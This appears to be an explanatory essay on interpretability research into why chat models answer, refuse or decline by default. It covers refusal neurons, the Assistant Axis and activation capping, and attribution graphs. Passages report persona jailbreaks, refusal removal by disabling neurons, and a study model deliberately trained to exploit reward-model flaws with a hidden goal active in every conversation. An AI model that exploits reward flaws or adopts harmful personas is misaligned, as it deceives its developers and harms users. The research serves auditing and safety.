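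Chat training seems to produce refusal partly by strengthening something that base models already have. Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions from two chat models also produced refusals in the matching base models. Those base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. A third base model, which predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were blunter and seemed to work differently.

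Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared eight base models with their chat versions at the level of single neurons. They selected the 0.1% of neurons in the MLP blocks whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Disabling these neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight chat models. In Qwen2.5 72B, refusals fell from 78% to 8%. The base models had similar neurons in their late layers, but changing their activity altered the content of the text without making the models refuse or comply.

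In one of their examples, the base version of a small Llama model was asked "How do I pick a lock?" and repeated the question over and over, while the chat version refused. With the selected neurons disabled, the base model wrote that lock picking is a skill people can learn, and the chat model began a guide for the user. The chat model still replied as an assistant, so that habit must come at least partly from something other than these neurons.

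Herring and colleagues' method could not have found that something else, because it detects only differences between harmful and harmless prompts. They also excluded any neuron that was among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts. This exclusion makes sense when looking for the cause of refusals, but it could remove neurons that help produce every answer.

When a model writes out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning can push it more actively toward answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that reasoning that leads toward compliance still makes the model more likely to comply after researchers stop steering the model. Whether a model answers can therefore depend on what it has already written as well as on the strength of a refusal signal.

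The first reading therefore explains fairly well how ordinary chat models choose between answering and refusing. It explains poorly what produces the answer, because a base model can fail to refuse and still not answer. Whatever the base model lacks may also contribute to refusals. A comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues describes a test of Pythia 12B, an older base model, which refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, although often with a reply that it didn't understand.

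## Persona steering and the position of the default assistant

The informal test of Pythia 12B suggests that a base model may lack, among other things, a character to play. Researchers can look for such characters in a model's activations with the same kind of subtraction that produces refusal directions. In 2026, one group used this method to study the default assistant.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait.

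Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same method for 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair telling a chat model to show the trait and the other telling it to do the opposite. For "impolite", the first might ask for harsh replies and the second for polite and respectful ones. The chat model answered questions under both instructions, and a judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. If the scores differed enough, Lu and colleagues took the average activation for the answers showing the trait and subtracted the average for the answers showing its opposite.

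The reference in this example is a model told to be polite. Chat models are usually polite anyway, so the reference is close to the ordinary assistant, as it is for most unwelcome traits. The vector then represents what changes when the assistant becomes rude.

A vector for "polite" would be roughly the "impolite" vector with its sign reversed. We can't tell from either vector where the default lies, so we have to measure it separately. Suppose impolite answers average 10 along the "impolite" vector and polite ones average 0. Answers without any instruction might average 0, 3 or even −1, and the vector would be the same in each case.

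A persona vector can also contain more than the trait it is named after. If a model answers harmful requests when told to be evil and refuses them when told to be good, the "evil" vector will include part of the difference between answering and refusing. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors may overlap with refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined steering more generally in three models and found that steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviors, although the typical significant change was only 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

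### The default among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues' main experiment measured where the default assistant lies among many characters in three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Combining every instruction with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. For the default, they collected another 1,200 responses by asking the same questions once with no instruction and once with each of four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself".

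A judge model then classified each response as fully in character, partly in character (the role-playing model still called itself an AI) or out of character. Lu and colleagues discarded the out-of-character responses and averaged the activations for the other two kinds separately. This gave them 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They analyzed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component had much the same meaning in all three models. It ran from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end to the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other.

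The default was very close to the second end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer edge on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten. Lu and colleagues had calculated the components from the roles alone, so nothing in the method forced the default to an extreme.

They then defined the Assistant Axis directly as a contrast:

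axis = mean activation of the default − mean of the role vectors

For this calculation, Lu and colleagues used only the roles that the model had played fully. The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the contrast for other models, because the first component might represent something else. But the contrast always places the default above the average role, because it is the direction from the average role to the default. The evidence that the default is unusual among these characters therefore comes from the first component.

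The Assistant Axis might show that the trained-in voice was missing in the earlier example of the chat model told to talk like a pirate. The pirate was among the five roles least similar to Qwen's default, so the replies would probably score well below Qwen's usual value.

Lu and colleagues also found that the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 responses to messages from a public chat dataset. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. Variance measures only differences between replies, so a habit that affected every reply equally would add to neither the explained nor the unexplained variance. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the model's default behavior is explained by persona.

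### Steering, drift and capping

Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. Lu and colleagues gave the models roles, such as lawyer or debugger, that they normally adopt while still calling themselves an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave its name as Qwen when asked while playing a debugger. Steered away from the default, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical when steered strongly.

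Steering toward the default made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask for a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the harmful question alone. Steering significantly reduced harmful responses, usually without making the models refuse. For example, when asked to play an eco-extremist and explain how to disrupt businesses, the steered Llama suggested boycotts. The axis therefore does more than trigger refusals, although Zhong and Li's experiments also suggest that a persona can control whether a refusal reaches the output.

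A model's position can also change during a conversation, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chat models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests a gradual process. The meaning of a user's message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant's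 usual range, and when the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated trials. The default came back without anyone asking for it, as we would expect from a fallback.

Coding may not always keep a model near its default. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the context from different points in a real 1,242-turn session with Claude Code, a coding agent, then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. As a control, they gave the models meaningless filler text of the same length. 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler, on a four-point scale of how much they sounded like an assistant. One model chose Python after the session but said it had no preferences when asked after the filler.

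The two results don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues measured activations during short conversations about code, while Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions after a long session. The scoring also treats disclaiming preferences as the proper assistant behavior, but a developer who wanted an assistant with opinions might not consider the answer "Python" a departure.

To keep models near the default, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activation's position along the axis. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum, the rule is

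new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the activation's position is 3, the rule adds 2 units of v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 8, the rule changes nothing. The best value of τ was about the average position of the default responses, and the rule worked best when applied at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Capping also changed the model's responses in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model told the user they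 were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model responded more cautiously.

These experiments are good evidence that the axis has a causal role. They also give a contrastive explanation of the bread recipe's voice, which is that the model sounded like an assistant rather than a bard because its activations were near one end of the axis. But capping works without anyone knowing what is at that end, because it just keeps the activation close to the default's average position.

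### How the alternatives shape the description

The direction of the axis depends on both averages that define it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first high for plain speech and the second high for patience, and the default is at (4, 3). If the roles are patient but theatrical, with an average of (0, 3), the axis is (4, 0) and the assistant stands out as plain-spoken. If the roles are plain-spoken but impatient, with an average of (4, 0), the axis is (0, 3) and the assistant stands out as patient. The two axes are perpendicular, even though the default is the same.

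The real axis is much more stable than this when researchers choose other roles from the same list. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recalculated it for Qwen from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, almost the same as the 0.969 between two runs of their procedure. With only five roles as the reference, all from the far end of the axis, the similarity was still 0.831.

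However, a random sample from a list will usually have about the same average as the list, and the five distant roles lay in the direction the original axis had already picked out. A better test would use a list compiled for a different purpose, such as 275 professions or 275 political outlooks. The agreement among Lu and colleagues' three models doesn't settle this either, because all three played the same roles.

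Comparing the assistant with something other than role-played characters gives a different description of it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) contrasts the assistant's side of a conversation with the user's. In this comparison, the most assistant-like traits are accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the similarities are modest. "Patient" falls slightly on the user's side, whereas Lu and colleagues found it among the traits most similar to Llama's default. The two studies also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute this reversal entirely to what the assistant is compared with.

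A third possible reference is a character in a story the model writes. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B's replies as the default assistant with its replies as four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with stories it wrote. The study used a sparse autoencoder to find features active in each setting. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog, but almost never in stories. A feature for being a Google language model was active in 11% to 67.7% of samples, depending on the persona.

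Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds to it. If they are right, subtracting the average role from the default removes much of that core. The emotion feature would cancel completely if it were equally strong in both, and mostly if it were somewhat stronger in the default. Comparing the assistant with story characters reveals the feature because those characters lack it.

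| Reference | What stands out about the assistant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played characters | Transparent, grounded, flexible | Lu and colleagues |
| The user in a conversation | Accommodating, rational, cooperative | *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* |
| Characters in stories | Validates emotions, offers help, identifies as an AI | Danilov and colleagues |

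The story comparison would also have missed anything that the model does both as an assistant and as a storyteller. Danilov and colleagues wanted to explain the differences between settings, so they discarded features that were about equally active in all of them.

The measured axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo and colleagues translated the instructions and questions into 30 other languages and calculated a separate axis for each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference from English. An AI did the translations and no native speakers checked them, so poor translation might explain some of it.

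The English default can't serve as the standard for capping in other languages. When Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default along the English axis, it fell below the English minimum in all 30 other languages. In each of those languages, capping would have pushed the ordinary assistant toward the English one, as though it had drifted. A low score on the axis may therefore mean either that the model has left its default or that its default in that language differs from the English one.

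### Does a "generalist" have values?

Lu and colleagues also compared the default with each role separately. The generalist was among the most similar roles in all three models, and the interpreter and the synthesizer were in two. The closest traits varied more across models. Gemma's default was closest to "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's to "pensive" and "educational", and Llama's to "strategic" and "diplomatic".

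This suggests something about the assistant's manner but little about its values. Two generalists may disagree about whether a charity should fund malaria nets or schools, or whether to tell a dying patient the truth. An interpreter's job is to convey what other people think. Learning that a chat model resembles an interpreter would not help a developer much in predicting what it would do when honesty conflicts with kindness.

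The resemblance may also be partly trivial, because the vector for a role near the assistant's end of the axis may be close to the default only because the instruction changed little. Models usually keep calling themselves an AI when they play these roles. When Gemma was asked to be a generalist, it explained that it was not one in the way a human is and offered to act as a research assistant. If the instruction did change little, we would learn more from the resemblance about the generalist role than about the default assistant.

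Distance along the axis shows how far a model has moved from its default, but it isn't a reliable guide to the values of the character the model has adopted. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The model gave harmful responses more often in roles further from the default, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied more often.

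Lu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their list of roles is probably incomplete, and a single straight direction probably doesn't capture everything about the assistant. Some of its character may be encoded in the network's weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. They suggest that future work could connect the activations to a model's preferences and values, which their map of broad character types doesn't cover. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that even the people who shape the assistant "don't fully know" who it is.

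The default assistant may not be a complete character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, whose gaps a model fills with patterns from its training data. If so, the model might have no settled view about the malaria nets until someone asks, and its answer could depend on the wording of the question. In that case, a better map of characters wouldn't reveal a consistent value behind the answers.

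### Traces of the assistant in base models

The best reply to these doubts is that the axis helps explain where the default came from. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two chat models and used it to steer the matching base models, which they prompted with openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant produced more completions about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer about religious or spiritual purposes. It also produced more self-descriptions such as friendly, kind or helpful.

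In the base models, steering along the axis mainly brought out helpful human characters, so the axis represents more than whether a model calls itself an AI. One could have doubted this because Lu and colleagues calculated the axis from role-play in which the model never mentioned being an AI. They suggest that the assistant inherits much from these human characters and that later training adds other associations, including being an AI.

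They also had the base version of Gemma process the responses that the chat version had written, and repeated the component analysis. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's, and the two models' vectors for each role had similarities above 0.99. These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because both models were processing the same words. The base model's activations might reflect a bard's vocabulary in the text even if the model would not write like a bard itself. The steering experiment is better evidence, because in it the base models wrote their own text.

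Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take these results as evidence for a broader account, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and later training selects and refines one of them. On this account, the assistant is warm because the pretraining text included helpful people and later training favored them over other characters. This explains the default, but it is still a contrastive explanation, because it explains why the model plays this character rather than another. It is also general. It can explain why a chat model sounds more like a consultant than a prophet, but nobody has traced a particular habit, such as the length of its recipes, to particular characters in the training text.

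Marks and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this evidence. Researchers may find it easier to interpret representations that a model learned during pretraining than ones it developed later. If so, researchers would keep finding familiar characters even if much of the assistant were new.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. They ask whether some goal-directed behavior could come from outside the assistant, or even from outside every character the model simulates. The Assistant Axis couldn't settle that question, because anything that worked the same way in the assistant and in all 275 roles would cancel in the subtraction.

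## Circuits that are on by default

An attribution graph traces how a model produces one token in response to one prompt. Because it is not a difference between two averages, as the Assistant Axis is, it can include parts of the computation that are the same in every conversation. Researchers at Anthropic used these graphs to find a default in one of the company's chat models, along with features that turn it on and others that turn it off. This is the strongest evidence that interpretability research can explain defaults as well as departures from them.

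### Tracing a single prompt

A single neuron often serves several unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLP blocks using features. Each feature is inactive on most text, and many represent a recognizable concept, such as Texas. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model from October 2024, has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any token.

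The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidates for the next token, and error nodes, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. An edge is the direct influence of one node on another:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total is above a threshold. The sum is exact only because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt being studied. Researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation.

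Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes a second network that approximates Haiku, the researchers checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

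Unlike an activation patching score, an edge doesn't depend on a second prompt, so a feature gets credit for its influence even if it is equally active in every conversation. An edge still has an implicit reference, since it measures how much the total would change if the source were at zero, but most features are at zero most of the time.

### "Can't answer" unless something suppresses it

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. It apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. When they left out the labels that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant and had it continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guessed pickleball.

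In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Some of the input to that group came directly from "Assistant" features, which are active in a wide range of Human/Assistant conversations. Other input came from features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

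When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers were active this time, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. These made-up numbers show what we would lose by subtracting one prompt from the other:

| Input to "can't answer" | Batkin | Jordan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistant" features | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar name | 3 | 0 | 3 |
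| Known answer | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | −2 | 11 |

Suppose "can't answer" turns on whenever the total is above zero. The input from the "Assistant" features makes declining the default, even though it cancels in the last column. With neither an unfamiliar name nor a known answer, the total would be 6, so "can't answer" would still be on.

Lindsey and colleagues infer from the direct connection that "can't answer" is on by default in any such conversation. This is plausible, but the connection alone doesn't prove it. If the threshold were 7, the "Assistant" features could turn on "can't answer" only in combination with an unfamiliar name, and declining would no longer be the default.

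Their experiments mostly supported the proposed circuit. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan conversation, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their natural activations to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

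The circuit explains why the model answered rather than declined, and this explanation meets Lipton's condition because the "known answer" features have no counterpart when the model declines. If the same circuit handles recipes, the model gives one for bread partly because bread is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features.

This circuit also accounts for some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, even though it couldn't recall a paper. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it declined without any intervention, but it made up an answer when they activated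 the same features. Recognizing a name can therefore turn off the default refusal even when the model can't recall the requested fact.

Haiku declines by default only for a certain kind of request. When someone asks it for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, features for harmful requests trigger the refusal, so refusing is the deviation. A role can also change what happens. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model playing a young child was asked a math question it could normally answer, and the role boosted an "I don't know" feature. We can't infer from this how often Haiku declines in practice, since most everyday questions may concern familiar things.

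Comparison still helped the researchers find the circuit. The graph for Batkin showed what turns the default on, but a graph shows only active features, so the Jordan graph would normally omit the suppressed "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues identified such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which showed what turns the default off. They expect this strategy to be key to many future analyses.

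### Do other models decline by default?

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or vice versa.

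Boosting the best "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about where LeBron James was born. Boosting the best "known" feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The features came from the base version of Gemma but affected the chat version, which suggests that chat training used an existing recognition mechanism.

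When Ferrando and colleagues prevented Gemma 2 2B from writing to the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer far less often. Gemma may therefore decline because it detects an unfamiliar name, rather than by default. But the "unknown" feature might be on for every name until recognition turns it off, as seems to happen in Haiku. Their scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because any feature equally active on known and unknown names scores zero.

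Newer models may start from the opposite default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply, they measured

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

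and divided it among the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. The contributions favored answering through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The push to abstain came later and was often too weak. On average, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues selected the components of their circuit by how differently they contributed on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component that pushed equally hard toward answering every question would not have qualified. The circuit is therefore weak evidence that answering is the default in these models and abstaining is a correction. Surprisingly, disabling the components that they labeled as promoting answers switched far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%).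 The researchers explain that these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart rather than simply pushing it to answer.

Chat models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *PopQA* is a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 62.9% of its *PopQA* questions, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. A model's most frequent behavior may differ from its fallback, but such different rates make it unlikely that a single account of declining fits every model.

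Recognition doesn't explain everything, either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with questions about made-up subjects, which should all have been unfamiliar. Whether the models invented an answer depended strongly on the type of fact requested, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They hallucinated more when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one fixed calculation takes the model from a subject to its answer. The researchers suggest that such a calculation produces something even for a subject that doesn't exist, but they haven't tested this mechanism directly.

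### A hidden goal that is active in every conversation

Attribution graphs can also reveal defaults that a developer would not want. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chat model's responses during training. The model was first trained on documents about a fictional study that listed the flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of them and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit listed flaws that this further training had not covered.

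One feature represented the flaws described in the study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the study or the flaws. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements, both with and without the Human/Assistant format. The feature was active on all 100 with the format, but on only one without it, a request for a poem about Paris (one of the flaws concerned poems). Five other features that seemed related were active on 19% to 100% of the formatted texts and at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

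These features received direct input from the "Assistant" features. Lindsey and colleagues think training tied the flaws to the assistant character because this was the simplest way for the model to learn the goal.

A feature that is always active can't by itself explain why the model behaves differently in different conversations. The graphs show that it acts together with features for the conversation's subject. After writing a poem, the model usually added a rhyme about it. The flaw features and the poetry features jointly promoted this rhyme, and suppressing the flaw features reduced its probability from about 48% to 12%. After listing law schools, the model reminded the user to call 911 in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the flaw features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

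If we compared the poem with the law schools, we would find the features for poetry and law, but the flaw features would largely cancel out. We could then explain why the model added a rhyme rather than a reminder to vote, but not why it added anything.

The goal did not control all of the model's behavior, however. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the flaw features contributed only weakly. Most of the influence came from features that are active in recipes without chocolate, such as those for herbs, and that had a direct connection to the word "chocolate". Training had apparently built the habit of adding chocolate into the way the model handles recipes. The flaw features still mattered, since steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables".

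Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for a model's most ingrained characteristics by inspecting the features tied to the Human/Assistant format. This is promising because it targets what most comparisons between conversations cancel out. But the researchers knew about the planted goal in advance, and the model had learned a ready-made concept of it from the documents. A tendency that no text describes might not have its own feature. The soup example also shows that a habit can depend mainly on features unrelated to the format.

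### "Boring" circuits

Researchers may leave a model's default behavior unexplained even when their attribution graph contains it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt as "boring", meaning that their role is basic and obvious. When the model does addition, for example, many features indicate that the prompt is about math, and many others make the model likely to output a number. The researchers say these features are essential but set them aside to study how the model chooses the number.

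Ignoring the boring features is sensible when explaining arithmetic. But for the bread recipe, the features that make the model write English, adopt a helpful tone and format a list would probably count as boring too, and they are the ones we want to understand. Like Lipton's mechanic, the researchers could do their job without studying the whole mechanism, but the graph records at least some of what they left out, so someone could examine it later.

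A habit can also be hard to recognize because no single feature represents it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all of them. Features also tended to become more specific as the second network grew. If a habit as simple as saying "during" is split among several features, a helpful tone might be as well. An auditor who looked for one feature active in every conversation would then miss it.

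Each graph also explains only one of the hundreds of tokens in a recipe. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) addresses this for Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B by building graphs for selected words throughout a response and merging them. It ranks features by their average importance across those words, which favors features that matter in many places. This method seems well suited to studying tone, though the paper is about responses to suicidal thoughts.

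The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of those successes. One common reason for failure is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph showed that information had come from option B but not how the model identified B as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

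The second network may also reach the same output by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true mechanism was known. The type of network that Ameisen and colleagues used could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. So the direct edge from "Assistant" to "can't answer" might stand for a longer chain. The experiments on "known answer" features don't rule this out, because they tested a different connection.

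### Constants and features that are almost always active

A default can also disappear before anyone draws a graph, when researchers break activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations as

reconstruction = b + sum of (feature activation × feature direction)

where b, the bias term, is the same for every input. Suppose the first number in a model's activations is 10 on every text. The autoencoder could represent this with a feature that is always active, or it could put the 10 in b. Training penalizes active features but not the bias, so the second option is cheaper. The 10 then belongs to no feature, and a researcher who read through the whole list of features would find no trace of it.

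Some researchers remove the constant part of the activations on purpose. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the average activation before training and notes that the features therefore capture variation around the average, not what the examples share.

Whether a feature's activity is constant depends on the training text. Lindsey and colleagues found the flaw features with a network trained only on pretraining data, where the flaws rarely come up. Its features therefore had to distinguish text about the flaws from other text, which made their activity in every conversation easy to notice. If the researchers had trained the network only on the model's own conversations, a bias term could have absorbed much of that activity.

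A feature that is nearly always active does not necessarily end up in the bias, because its strength may vary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that these were artifacts of training and had tried to remove them with extra penalties.

To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

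Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, near the end of the network, raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter. One pair helps control how confident the model's predictions are. Several pairs seem to track the topics of the text, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Averaging such a feature over many prompts would reveal little about what it does in any one of them.

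The researchers explained less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Their main results also come from autoencoders for the base version of Gemma, which wasn't trained to play an assistant character. The identified features help with writing almost any text, so they may contribute to the bread recipe, but they can't explain why a chat model writes one in the assistant's voice.

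## Changing the reference so that the default becomes the difference

Comparing a chat model's responses to two prompts cancels out whatever it does on both, including writing in an assistant's voice. To explain that voice, we can instead compare the chat model with its base model on the same prompt. Given a request for a bread recipe, for example, the base model might just repeat the request, and we can ask why only the chat model answered like an assistant. The default is then the fact to be explained, and the base model's text is the foil. The reference could also be an earlier version of the chat model or a chat model from another developer.

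Suppose three numbers in a model's activations represent fluent English, the assistant's voice and refusal. In the chat model, these numbers are (5, 6, 0) for a prompt about bread and (5, 6, 8) for a prompt about anthrax. For the bread prompt, they are (5, 0, 0) in its base model and (0, 0, 0) in the same network before any training.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Chat model on anthrax minus chat model on bread | (0, 0, 8) |
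| Chat model on bread minus base model on bread | (0, 6, 0) |
| Chat model on bread minus untrained network on bread | (5, 6, 0) |

Comparing the model with the base model reveals the assistant's voice but not its use of English, which both models share. Comparing it with the untrained network reveals both, but this comparison is the hardest to interpret because almost everything about the two networks differs.

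### Explaining a change between two versions

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose treating the change between two versions of a model as the thing to explain. They start from a series of versions, or checkpoints, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. Each results from an intervention on the one before, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Researchers choose a behavior, measure it in each checkpoint with a metric B, and count a change as a shift if it exceeds a threshold ε:

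|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

In one example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% needs explaining. The explanation has to draw on both versions and the intervention between them, because you can't tell from the last version alone which of its features are new.

They tried this on a small Qwen chat model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies, and the fine-tuning lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 points (95% confidence interval). As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on correct advice, which had no significant effect. Copying activations from the original model into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned one raised its rate by 11.8 points, and copying in the other direction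 lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Copying into an early layer instead made no significant difference.

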